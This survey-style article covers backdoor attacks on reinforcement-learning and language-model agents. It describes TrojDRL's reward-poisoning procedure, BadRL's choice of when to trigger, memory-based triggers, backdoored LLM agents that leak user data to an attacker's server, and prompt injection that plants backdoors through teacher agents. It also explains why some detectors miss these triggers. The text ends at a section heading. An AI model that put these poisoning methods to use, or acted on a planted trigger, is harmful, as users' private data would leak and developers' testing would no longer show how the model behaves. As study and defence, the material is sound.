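# Backdoors in reinforcement learning agents and language-model agents

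## What a backdoor in an agent is

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and can later activate with a chosen signal, called the trigger. Until the trigger appears, the model performs about as well as an untouched one, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The idea comes from image classification. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case in which Gu and colleagues trained a street-sign classifier to read any stop sign with a square yellow sticker as a speed limit sign.

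An agent observes, acts, observes the result and acts again, whereas a classifier only labels its input. A single bad action can therefore change everything that comes after it. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) extended backdoor attacks from classifiers to agents that play Atari games, and later researchers planted backdoors in robot controllers and in language models that use tools. The same description of a backdoor applies to all these different systems.

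### The agent loop

For example, in a small grid world used by Ashcraft and colleagues, the agent starts in the top-left corner and has to reach a green goal square in the bottom-right. A row or column of lava crosses the grid, with one gap in it. The agent sees only the seven-by-seven block of squares in front of it, and can step forward, turn left or turn right. After each move, the environment returns a new observation and a numerical reward. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, enters the lava or reaches the time limit. Reaching the goal at step $t$, with at most $T$ steps allowed, gives a reward of $1 - 0.9\,t/T$, and every other reward is zero. If the limit is 100 steps, an agent that arrives at step 20 receives 0.82 and one that arrives at step 80 receives 0.28.

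Researchers write this loop down as a Markov decision process:

$$M = (S, A, P, R, \gamma)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states the world can be in, $A$ the set of actions, $P$ the probability of each next state given the present state and action, $R$ the reward, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the present state holds all the history that matters. The grid agent cannot see the whole grid, so it faces a partially observable process, which adds a set of observations and a rule for which observation the agent gets in each state. Papers on backdoors often write $s$ for whatever the network receives, whether it is a state or an observation.

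The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. In deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that it collects more reward. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy:

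$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G \mid s_0 = s\,]$$

The advantage compares one action with the policy's average behaviour in the same state:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Many training methods, including the one Kiourti and colleagues attack, make an action more probable when its advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative.

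An attacker can plant a backdoor without changing the learning algorithm. Suppose the grid agent faces a lava square. Stepping forward ends the episode with no reward, while turning either way leads to an average return of 0.8. If the half-trained policy steps forward one time in ten, the value of the state is 0.72, the advantage of stepping forward is −0.72 and the advantage of turning is +0.08. Training therefore teaches the agent not to step forward. Now suppose an attacker rewrites the rewards in episodes that carry a signal, so that lava gives a reward and the goal gives none. Stepping forward then has the positive advantage in those episodes, and the same update rule that taught the agent to avoid lava teaches it to enter lava when it sees the signal.

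### The definition of a backdoored policy

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, give the definition in its most compact form. Let $\pi_{cl}$ be a clean policy, $\pi_{tar}$ the behaviour the attacker wants, and $f(x)$ the observation $x$ with the trigger added. A backdoored policy $\pi_{bd}$ then meets two conditions:

$$\pi_{bd}(\cdot \mid x) \approx \pi_{cl}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \pi_{bd}(\cdot \mid f(x)) \approx \pi_{tar}(\cdot \mid f(x))$$

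The grid agent heads for the gap and the green square unless its observation contains the trigger, in which case it steps into the lava. The trigger may be a patch of pixels in a single frame, or it may span several steps. *PolicyGuard* (2026) also covers triggers made up of an opponent's moves, which reach the agent through play without anyone editing its observation.

How close is "approximately equal"? Yu and colleagues compare the probabilities of actions. Kiourti and colleagues compare returns instead. Write $J(\pi, E)$ for the expected return of a policy in environment $E$, and $\tilde{E}$ for the same environment with the trigger present. Their attacker keeps $|J(\pi_{cl},E) - J(\pi_{bd},E)|$ below a small tolerance and makes the loss under the trigger, $J(\pi_{cl},E) - J(\pi_{bd},\tilde{E})$, as large as possible. They then add a control condition on the clean policy:

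$$|J(\pi_{cl},E) - J(\pi_{cl},\tilde{E})| < \varepsilon$$

The trigger should make little difference to an agent that nobody has tampered with. If the trigger garbled the observation so badly that any agent would walk into the lava, repeated lava deaths would not be evidence of a backdoor. Clean models also give a baseline for success rates. On a harder grid where the trigger was a pattern of lava squares, Ashcraft and colleagues scored backdoored models at 93% on the triggered task, but clean models at 23 to 25%. Part of that baseline probably comes from the scoring, which accepted normal behaviour as correct if the agent never saw the trigger. The gap of about 70 points is still a better guide to the poisoning's effect than the 93%.

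Return is a rather crude measure of harm. A backdoor that makes an agent leak a customer's address and then finish the customer's order may not reduce the agent's return, even though the attack clearly succeeded. Defining backdoors by actions covers this case. It is also stricter about stealth, because two grid agents can earn the same reward by taking different routes to the goal. Yu and colleagues base a defence on small differences of this kind in the action probabilities.

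The trigger must also be rare. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), include this in their definition of a trojan because a frequent trigger would harm normal performance and make users suspicious. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, require that triggered states never occur in the clean task. This stricter requirement makes proofs easier, but it excludes in-distribution triggers, the arrangements of ordinary objects that Ashcraft and colleagues study, because these can in principle appear by chance.

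### Measuring the attack

Rathbun and colleagues measure attack success differently depending on the kind of action the agent takes. When the agent picks from a short list of actions, they use the probability that it takes any action other than the target in a triggered state, averaged over states. The attacker wants this error near zero. A robot's motor commands are continuous numbers, so no policy will match the target exactly. In that case, they use the largest difference between the action taken and the target action in any one component.

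One measure of clean performance is the absolute difference between the values of the poisoned and clean policies, averaged over states. This is stricter than comparing total returns, where a gain in some states could hide a loss in others. Most experiments simply run the agent without the trigger and report its average return or the share of tasks it completes.

The attack success rate in published results depends heavily on whether researchers count each step or each whole task as a trial. If a policy takes the target action in half of all triggered steps, the attack's success rate per step is 50%. If each episode contains ten triggered steps and the choices are independent, the policy takes the target action at least once in 99.9% of episodes. Both figures are correct, but they can't be compared directly.

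Poisoning rates also need to be compared with care, because papers calculate them from different totals. Kiourti and colleagues report altering as little as 0.025% of training states, but that was still 20,000 states in a run of 80 million. *CS-GBA* (2026), an attack on agents that learn from recorded data, works within a budget of about 5% of recorded steps. Ashcraft and colleagues poisoned two of every ten environments running in parallel. These rates are little help in judging which attack takes less effort.

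### The same loop in text

Vassilev and colleagues describe a language-model agent as software that prompts a model repeatedly, carries out the function calls in its output and puts the results into the next prompt. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat this as a partially observable decision process. The observations are user messages, tool results and other feedback from the environment. The actions are either ordinary text, which doesn't change the outside world, or structured calls, which fetch information or change something. The objective is again the expected discounted return. They treat training a chatbot on human preferences as the degenerate case, in which the episode ends after one prompt and one response.

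*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates the loop with a text game. The agent issues the command "go south" and the game returns "You are in front of a garden". The loop is the same as in the grid world, except that it uses text and the model produces each command piece by piece. The game acts only on the finished command, so the reward is assigned at the end of the command.

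*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) applies the reinforcement-learning definition of a backdoor to language-model agents almost unchanged. The policy switches to a malicious mode if the trigger text occurs in the observation and behaves normally otherwise. In the paper's experiments with shopping, airline and web-browsing tasks, the malicious action is a tool call that sends private user information to the attacker's server. The paper reports the share of tasks in which the agent makes this call and the share of tasks it completes. An attack that scores high on both is dangerous because users get what they asked for and have no reason to look further.

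The grid agent and the language-model agent may be trained differently. Developers often fine-tune language-model agents on recorded examples of good behaviour, without a reward. An attacker then only needs to add examples that pair an observation containing the trigger with the malicious call. Both kinds of agent run in the same loop, however they were trained.

### Adversarial examples, training failures and prompt injection

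To make an adversarial example, an attacker computes a small change to the input that exploits a weakness already in the model, and leaves the model itself unchanged. In the grid, the attacker would adjust the numbers in the observation until a clean agent mistook lava for floor. Kiourti and colleagues include the control condition to distinguish this kind of attack from a backdoor, because an adversarial input harms the clean policy, while a backdoor trigger should hardly affect it.

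In a backdoor attack, somebody tampers with the agent before the trigger arrives. This description is safer than the one from Vassilev and colleagues, who state that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. Their statement is a useful rule of thumb, but it is too narrow. They themselves allow for an attacker who alters the training code, and *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes an attack, InfrectroRL, that edits the parameters of a finished policy and uses no training data.

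A backdoor differs from an ordinary training failure because an attacker chose the condition that triggers the failure and can produce it at will. An agent that rarely met lava beside the right-hand wall during training may walk into it there without any attacker being involved, though from the outside this looks much like a backdoor failure. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists uncompromised models that misbehave under a separate heading, including those that satisfy the letter of an objective but miss its purpose.

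Prompt injection is easy to confuse with a backdoor because both can reach a language-model agent through a web page. Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. The injected text must contain the attacker's instruction, and it can work on a model that nobody has tampered with. A backdoor trigger can be an innocent phrase that contains no instruction, because training has already linked the phrase to the action. A filter that searches incoming text for commands may therefore miss the trigger.

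A prompt injection can also plant a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues consider a developer who uses a strong "teacher" agent to collect examples for training a cheaper one. The teacher visits a compromised page that contains both a trigger and an injected instruction. It follows the instruction, and the record of its action enters the training set. The cheaper agent learns to take the same action when it sees the trigger, so the attacker no longer needs to include the instruction. NIST's notice groups prompt injection with data poisoning and lists models with intentionally placed backdoors separately. That is workable for a call for comments, but the categories overlap because poisoned data is one of the main ways backdoors get into models.

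### Where the attacker stands

How alarming an attack is depends a good deal on how much access it assumes. Five positions recur:

- A hired trainer, the "strong" attacker of Kiourti and colleagues, can change observations, actions and rewards throughout training.
- Whoever supplies the training environment controls what it sends back but cannot dictate the agent's choices, and the malicious simulator that Rathbun and colleagues study cannot even read the rewards.
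- A data contributor alters part of a dataset and has no hand in the training that follows.
- A model supplier releases parameters with the backdoor already inside, and relies on its surviving whatever clean training the customer adds.
- Somebody in the deployed environment shows the agent the trigger, as an opponent in a game or the author of a web page, and may also corrupt the material an agent collects while it works.

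The definition is somewhat harder to apply in a deployed environment. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) includes memory entries, workflows and skills (packaged instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a task) among the components that can lie dormant until a particular context arises. A poisoned memory entry does not alter the model's parameters, but the two conditions can still hold if $\pi$ stands for the whole system, including memory and skills, rather than the neural network alone.

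## The first trojans in game-playing agents, 2019–2020

Research on image classifiers had already shown how a backdoor gets into a model and why users miss it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who hires an outside trainer and accepts the finished network if it scores well enough on the customer's own test images. A malicious trainer copies some training images, adds a small mark and a false label to each copy, and trains as usual. For handwritten digits, the attack worked when marked images made up only 10% of the training set. In a street-sign classifier, a yellow sticker caused about 90% of stop signs to be misclassified, while average accuracy on clean images fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. Retraining the network's final layers to recognise Swedish signs weakened the backdoor but did not remove it.

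This method depends on false labels, but a reinforcement-learning agent learns from rewards instead. Two groups published ways around this problem in early 2019. In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) trained an agent with memory to cross a grid to the user's destination, or to the attacker's if a trigger had appeared on the way. During training, they switched from the user's rewards to the attacker's when the trigger appeared. The backdoor sometimes activated without the trigger. On an empty 23-by-23 grid, a layout not used in training, the agent walked to the attacker's destination.

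Kiourti and colleagues released TrojDRL a month later and described it as the first training-time trojan attack on deep reinforcement learning agents. In the version published at the Design Automation Conference in 2020, they claimed only the first such attack on A3C, a widely used training algorithm. They also cited the grid agent's accidental activations and presented TrojDRL as avoiding the resulting loss of normal performance.

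### How TrojDRL plants a backdoor

A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) trains an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates the value of each state. The advantage is the difference between the return that followed an action and the critic's estimate. TrojDRL alters only what passes between the agent and the game, leaving both network designs and the update rule unchanged.

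At regular intervals during training, the attacker does the following:

1. The attacker overwrites a 3×3 block of pixels in the top left corner of the game image with a grey square.
2. The agent chooses an action, which an attacker with enough access may replace.
3. The attacker sets the reward to +1 if the action is the target action and to −1 if it is any other.
4. The algorithm computes the advantages and updates both networks as usual.

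In symbols, the altered state is

$$\tilde{s} = (1-m)\circ s + m\circ\Delta$$

where $m$ is 1 at the pixels under the patch and 0 elsewhere, $\Delta$ holds the shade of grey, and $\circ$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The game's own rewards are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, so no single poisoned reward stands out. The attacker also fixes the two rewards in advance, whatever is happening in the game. Later researchers call this static reward poisoning, and *SleeperNets* (2024) contains a proof that it can fail.

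The attacker has to punish other actions in patched states with a reward of −1, as well as reward the target action with +1. If the patch only ever appeared with the target action and a reward of +1, the critic would soon predict a high return whenever the patch appeared. The advantage, which is the return minus that prediction, would then shrink towards zero, and the agent would learn that patched states are good without learning which action to take in them.

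A simplified calculation shows the effect. Ignore all later rewards, and let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes the target action in a patched state. Then

$$V(\tilde{s}) = p(+1) + (1-p)(-1) = 2p - 1$$

If the agent chooses the target action with probability $p$, that action has an advantage of $1-(2p-1) = 2(1-p)$, and every other action has an advantage of $-2p$. Breakout has four actions, so an agent with no preference starts at $p = 0.25$, where the target action has an advantage of +1.5 and each of the others has −0.5. As training raises $p$ towards 1, the target action's advantage falls towards zero.

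When Kiourti and colleagues left out the −1 in a test on Breakout, the attack failed. According to the calculation above, it should still have had some effect, though a weaker one, because an action that earns +1 beats one that earns the game's usual zero. Random variation in the later rewards probably hid this effect.

The timing of the poisoning also mattered. The successful attack spaced its 20,000 altered states evenly through training, about one in every 4,000. Concentrating the same number at the beginning, middle or end of training did not plant the backdoor. Forgetting might explain why poisoning only at the beginning failed, but it cannot explain the failure at the end. Altering a million states, a little over 1%, kept the agent from learning Breakout at all. The attacker in these experiments set the schedule before training and never adjusted it to the agent's progress.

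### Strong and weak attackers

The strong attacker, who is the hired trainer, makes the agent take the target action in half of the patched states and a different action in the other half, so the agent receives the reward and the punishment equally often.

The weak attacker, who controls only the training environment, adds the patch, observes the agent's action, and then sets the reward to +1 if it is the target action and −1 if it is not. The method works because a half-trained agent still tries many actions and will sometimes take the target action by chance. The customer runs the training here and can watch it, so the attacker has more reason to alter as little as possible.

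Both of these attacks are targeted, meaning they aim to make the agent take one chosen action. In an untargeted attack, the attacker only wants the agent to play badly. TrojDRL's untargeted attack replaces the agent's action in each patched state with a random one and always gives a reward of +1. The critic learns to value patched states highly, no action stands out as better than the others, and the policy becomes nearly random when the patch appears. This attack requires more poisoned states than the targeted ones, between 80,000 and 320,000 depending on the game.

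Kiourti and colleagues also list an untargeted attack by a weak attacker, but their algorithm for untargeted attacks replaces the agent's actions, which a weak attacker cannot do. They report only one set of untargeted results. Their evidence for the weak attacker is therefore limited to targeted attacks.

### Results on Atari games

The preprint covers six games: Breakout, Pong, Qbert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. The trojaned agents scored about as well as clean ones when the patch was absent, and the targeted agents took the target action in 99 to 100% of patched states. One training run took about 2.4 hours on a machine with four graphics cards, so the attack needed no unusual computing power.

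Kiourti and colleagues also measured time to failure. They picked a random moment in a game, added the patch to every state from then on, and counted the states until the agent lost a life. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air, the average was 24 states for the strong targeted attack, 26 for the weak targeted attack and 20 for the untargeted attack, compared with 723 for a clean agent. About 20 states pass between hits, so the trojaned agents typically missed the next ball.

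The patch did no visible harm to the clean agent, which lasted an average of 613 states without it and 723 with it. The difference is small compared with the standard deviations, which were over 360 in both cases. Trojaned agents that never saw the patch lasted between 621 and 741 states.

The conference version drops Pong and gives slightly different figures for Breakout. It also shows how much the result depends on the game. The table gives the average number of patched states before the agent lost a life.

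| Game | Strong targeted | Weak targeted | Untargeted | Clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 | 27 | 32 | 822 |
| Qbert | 34 | 35 | 68 | 570 |
| Seaquest | 33 | 40 | 124 | 274 |
| Space Invaders | 75 | 140 | 102 | 221 |
| Crazy Climber | 423 | 483 | 446 | 664 |

The effect is largest in Breakout, by a wide margin. In Crazy Climber, a game about scaling a building, time to failure understates the damage. The average times for trojaned and clean agents are less than one standard deviation apart, but the clean agent gained an average of 13,870 points before losing a life, and the trojaned agents gained none.

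The weak attacker did nearly as well as the strong one in most of the games. Control over the agent's actions seems to be helpful but not necessary for the attacker, at least when the agent has only a few actions to choose from.

### Testing the defences built for classifiers

Kiourti and colleagues then tried to find their own backdoors with methods designed for image classifiers, including activation clustering. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) described this method in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They reasoned that a network classifies a marked stop sign as a speed-limit sign for a different reason than it does a real speed-limit sign, and that the difference should be visible in its internal activity. The method runs the training data through the trained network, records the activity of the last hidden layer, groups the examples by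 label and splits each group into two clusters. Clean groups tend to split about evenly, while in a poisoned group one cluster is much smaller and contains the poisoned examples. In their tests on images and film reviews, the method separated poisoned from legitimate examples more than 99% of the time.

The method did not find the trojan in Breakout. Only one training state in 4,000 carried the patch, too few to form a cluster. The agent also seemed to take the target action for two different reasons in ordinary play, whereas the method assumes one reason per label. Even in a sample where 10% of the frames were patched, those frames ended up inside one of the clean clusters. Splitting the data into three clusters did isolate them, but Kiourti and colleagues could tell only because they knew which frames they had patched.

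Activation clustering also requires the training data, which a dishonest trainer is unlikely to provide. So does the spectral signatures method, which removes statistically unusual training examples and then retrains the network. It is unclear how to retrain an agent this way, because the recorded states aren't labeled with correct actions, and sending the agent back to the environment could collect more poisoned data.

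The detection method in *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, needs only the trained network and some clean inputs. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that makes the network give that label to every input. A backdoor acts as a shortcut to its target label, so the change for that label should be far smaller than the changes for the others. On the targeted Breakout agent, the search produced a pattern close to the grey square, and Kiourti and colleagues concede that a defender who looked at it could claim to have found the trigger.

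Wang and colleagues' search produced four different patterns for the untargeted agent, one per action, and none matched the real trigger. They assume that a trigger sends inputs to one particular label and that most labels are unaffected. An untargeted trigger instead makes the agent choose among all its actions almost at random, so there is no shortcut to any single action for the search to find.

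The TrojDRL preprint concludes that existing defences for classifiers are not effective in reinforcement learning. This somewhat overstates the results, since one of the methods recovered the targeted trigger. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025), which compares TrojDRL with a stealthier attack, found that two defences designed for reinforcement learning neutralised TrojDRL in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders.

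### How far the early results reach

TrojDRL is much like a backdoored image classifier, since a patch of pixels leads to one fixed output. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the evaluation team for TrojAI, a programme of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, saw the same similarity. Because it was already building similar image trojans, the team turned to simpler triggers outside images. It later tried multi-agent settings and agents that act against their users after a period of good behaviour, both with mixed results.

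Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, describe one of the programme's early agents, which played Atari Boxing. It received numbers from the game's memory, such as the clock, the scores and the boxers' positions, instead of pixels. Ten copies of the game ran in parallel during training. In two of them, the attacker shifted all the numbers by a constant and reversed the sign of every reward. Over 100 test games, the agent averaged 52.22 points on normal input and −62.69 on shifted input. It had learned a whole losing strategy, rather than a single action as in TrojDRL. However, they give no score for a clean agent on shifted input, so some of the drop may come from the shifted numbers alone.

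The Atari agents all chose from a short list of actions. Robots and vehicles often need continuous outputs, such as a steering angle, and Kiourti and colleagues did not test their attack on those. They thought the attack would probably work there too, and pointed out that every defence they knew of assumed a short list of possible outputs.

The trigger was a more serious limitation. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) objected that the existing attacks required the power to edit an agent's observations at will, which confined the attacks to simple systems such as Atari games. No action in Breakout draws a grey square in the corner of the screen, so attackers would have to intercept the images on their way to the agent and keep the patch there for as long as they wanted the bad behaviour. Someone with that much control over a running system could often do damage without a backdoor.

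## Why one trigger can cost an agent a whole episode

In Kiourti and colleagues' Breakout experiments, the attacker had to keep the patch on the screen for an average of more than 20 consecutive frames before the agent lost a life. One wrong paddle movement usually does little harm, because the next can correct it. In other tasks, one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode. The damage depends on whether the agent can undo the action, whether it remembers the trigger, and when and how often the trigger appears.

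### Actions that the agent cannot undo

An agent that earns one point at every step of a 100-step episode can lose most of its return through one bad action. If a trigger at step 10 makes it take an action that ends the episode immediately, it keeps the nine points it has already earned and loses the other 91. If it instead needs five steps to recover and earns nothing during them, it loses only five points. By contrast, a classifier that mislabels one picture in 100 loses one percentage point of accuracy, wherever that picture comes in the sequence.

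The performance difference lemma puts this calculation in a general form. Let both policies run in the environment with the trigger, $\tilde{E}$, and ignore discounting. Then

$$J(\pi_{cl},\tilde{E}) - J(\pi_{bd},\tilde{E}) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_t,\;a\sim\pi_{bd}}\left[A_t^{\pi_{cl}}(s,a)\right]$$

where $d_t$ is the distribution of states that the backdoored policy reaches at step $t$, and $A_t^{\pi_{cl}}$ is the clean policy's advantage, counting rewards from step $t$ to the end. Each term measures how much worse the backdoored policy's action is than the clean policy's, assuming that the clean policy takes over from the next step. In the example, every term is zero except the one at step 10, where the advantage is −91 or −5.

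In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) derive the same identity for costs instead of rewards. They let one policy act for the first few steps and the other finish the episode, then move the switch one step at a time and add up the changes in cost.

The lemma holds exactly for any two policies, so it applies to backdoors without further assumptions. But it only adds up the harm, and whether any term is large depends on the environment.

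### The compounding-error bound

In imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total penalty from small copying errors can grow with the square of the task's length. If the agent picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states the expert visits, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, then the agent's total penalty over $T$ steps exceeds the expert's by at most $\varepsilon T^2$.

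One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make an error, and the other from the number of steps that an error can spoil. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The probability that the first error comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If the agent is lost from then on, it loses $T-t+1$ steps. The expected loss is therefore

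$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1} \;\lesssim\; \min(T,\ \varepsilon T^2)$$

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the sum comes to about 4.9 lost steps. If each error affected only the step where it occurred, the expected loss would be 0.1 steps. Doubling the episode to 200 steps raises the sum to 18.8, almost four times as much.

Ross and colleagues point out that some problems do show this quadratic growth, but they also prove a milder bound for tasks in which mistakes are easy to correct. If a wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert takes over afterward, and $\varepsilon$ is the learner's error rate in the states it visits, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. When the expert could recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only linearly with the length of the task.

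This bound is of limited use for backdoors. In the worked example, the trigger causes one wrong action in 100 steps, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $\varepsilon T^2$ is 100, the entire return. Losses of 91 and 5 both satisfy the bound, so it doesn't help to predict which one will occur. It also can't certify that an agent is safe if the tester has never shown the agent the trigger, because a backdoored policy can have an error rate of zero in ordinary tests, and the bound then applies only to episodes without the trigger. An attacker can also aim for the steps where an error reduces the return most, whereas copying errors are not targeted.

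Experiments on imitation learning don't settle the matter either. Many have found that errors compound and that agents do better when an expert corrects them while they practise, but *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) cautions that this improvement may have causes unrelated to the length of the task.

### A trigger that the agent remembers

A policy without memory returns to normal behaviour as soon as the trigger disappears, though it may by then be in a bad state. An agent with memory can keep misbehaving after the trigger is gone. Yang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with their grid-crossing agent, which used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of network that passes an internal state from each step to the next. The agent saw only the three-by-three block of squares around it. In one demonstration, a coloured patch entered its view at step 12 and vanished one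 step later. The agent then went to the attacker's destination in the top left corner instead of the user's in the top right.

The patch appeared at a random step in some training episodes, and the attacker's rewards then replaced the normal ones until the episode ended. To score well, the agent had to remember the patch until then. The training program also compared the agent's results with and without the patch, and more often chose the kind of episode on which the agent was doing worse.

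The agent trained on 17-by-17 grids with 30 holes. Without the trigger, the clean and backdoored agents had success rates within 1.4 percentage points of each other on that layout. Yang and colleagues then tried other layouts, with 1,000 trials on each. The table gives a selection of the results, and success in the last column means reaching the attacker's destination.

| Grid | Holes | Clean agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, trigger shown |
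|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 7 | 92.8% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
| 11×11 | 22 | 85.6% | 93.9% | 70.1% |
| 15×15 | 15 | 98.6% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| 19×19 | 19 | 99.5% | 96.2% | 99.4% |
| 23×23 | 46 | 96.4% | 91.4% | 96.5% |
| 27×27 | 27 | 99.8% | 79.5% | 99.6% |

The agent kept the attacker's goal in memory even on the largest grids. It did worst on the smallest, and Yang and colleagues suggest that its internal state may not have settled by the time the trigger arrived. But the large grids made the backdoor easier to notice. On the 27-by-27 grid, the backdoored agent reached the user's destination about 20 percentage points less often than the clean one. Part of that gap is probably due to accidental activation, which Yang and colleagues saw mostly in layouts unlike the training grids.

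The researchers also compared the network's internal activity in 350 runs with the trigger and 350 without. Some cells did not respond to the trigger, and others reacted briefly and returned to normal. In the backdoored agent only, a few cells moved to a new level and stayed there. When the researchers overwrote these cells by hand, the agent changed its destination but still avoided the holes. This is good evidence that the cells held the agent's goal.

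Yang and colleagues suggest further possibilities that they did not test. After seeing the trigger, an agent might behave normally until it reached a critical decision, or a second trigger might switch it back to normal. They also say that one frame of sensor input could permanently change how a vehicle drives, though their experiments used a much simpler setting, a grid of squares.

Wang and colleagues trained their LSTM agent to lose as quickly as possible after the trigger, because an LSTM's memory fades. A language-model agent may instead keep the trigger text in its context for the rest of a task.

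### Choosing the moment

In the worked example, a fatal trigger at step 90 would cost 11 points instead of 91. Cui, Han and colleagues (2023), in *BadRL*, built an attack around differences like this. They observe that attacking the opening state of Breakout would achieve little, since that state may have no direct bearing on whether the agent fails. Their attacker gives each state an "attack value":

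$$V_A(s) = Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s,a^\dagger)$$

Here $\pi^*(s)$ is the best action in state $s$, $a^\dagger$ is the target action, and $Q^*$ is the expected return from taking a given action and then playing optimally. The attack value is the target action's loss in the performance difference lemma when the clean policy is optimal. The attacker estimates $Q^*$ by playing in a simulator of the clean game, keeps a list of the attack values seen so far, and uses the trigger only in states whose values rank near the top. The attacker selects states this way both during training and after deployment.

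BadRL also adjusts the trigger's position and colours so that learning the backdoor changes the network in much the same direction as learning the game. Later training on clean states is then less likely to erase the backdoor. This allowed the attacker to poison only 0.002% to 0.003% of training steps, roughly a tenth of TrojDRL's lowest rate.

The version published at the AAAI conference in 2024 contains results for four Atari games. The drop in the table is the loss in performance relative to a normally trained agent.

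| Game | BadRL: training steps poisoned | BadRL: test steps triggered | BadRL: drop | TrojDRL: test steps triggered | TrojDRL: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.003% | 4.7% | 100% | 12.5% | 87.8% |
| Breakout | 0.003% | 0.5% | 84.9% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| Qbert | 0.002% | 1.0% | 75.9% | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| Space Invaders | 0.002% | 4.9% | 76.1% | 8.6% | 32.6% |

BadRL's agents took the target action in every triggered state. Without the trigger, they performed almost as well as normally trained agents, except in Qbert, where they did about 6% worse.

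The comparison with TrojDRL exaggerates the value of timing. In these tests, TrojDRL's Breakout agent took the target action in only 27% of triggered states, compared with 99 to 100% in the original experiments, probably because it had a smaller poisoning budget here. An agent that has barely learned a backdoor will do little damage no matter when the trigger appears. Pong gives a fairer comparison, because both attacks produced the target action almost every time. BadRL did more damage there while triggering well under half the share of steps that TrojDRL did, although its trigger was also better designed.

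Another comparison in Pong shows why the attack success rate is a poor measure of harm. Cui and colleagues tested a variant of BadRL that tuned the trigger differently. Both versions succeeded in 100% of triggered states, but the variant reduced the agent's performance by 59% and the main version reduced it by 100%. The variant applied the trigger at fewer steps, which the success rate does not reflect. Cui and colleagues therefore argue that researchers must also measure how much reward the agent loses.

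Even BadRL does not show that a single trigger can ruin a whole episode. Its trigger appears in about one step in 200 in Breakout and one in 20 in Space Invaders, so the agent may have seen several triggers before it failed. The attacker also has to judge each state while the game runs, besides editing the image as in TrojDRL, and this could be difficult outside a simulator. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), which tests attacks on a small wheeled robot, points out that an attacker may control only part of what a robot observes.

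### Many chances to meet the trigger

An attacker who cannot choose the moment may still succeed if the agent meets the trigger often enough. Suppose that each encounter has a 1% chance of causing a harmful action. If the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in $n$ encounters is

$$1-(1-0.01)^n$$

which is about 10% for ten encounters and 63% for 100. The cost still depends on whether the agent can recover. With one encounter at every step of the 100-point episode, the expected loss is about 37 points if the first harmful action ends the episode, and just under 5 if the agent recovers in five steps.

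Independence is a strong assumption here. Many policies always take their most probable action when deployed, so the same observation produces the same action each time. When Yang and colleagues tested grids without holes, all 1,000 trials on a grid were identical, so the success rate could only be 0% or 100%, and the trials gave no more information than a single trial would have.

If the 1% means the trigger always works in one of 100 situations and never in the others, an agent that keeps meeting the same randomly chosen situation has a 1% chance of taking a harmful action, even after 100 encounters. An agent that meets each of the 100 situations once is certain to take a harmful action. The same average rate is therefore compatible with any probability from 1% to 100% over 100 encounters, and the 63% figure is correct only if each encounter independently has a 1% chance of causing a harmful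 action.

Published success rates are seldom detailed enough to distinguish these cases. An average over states, like the one in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024), does not show which states occur together in an episode.

### Recovery, visible triggers and monitoring

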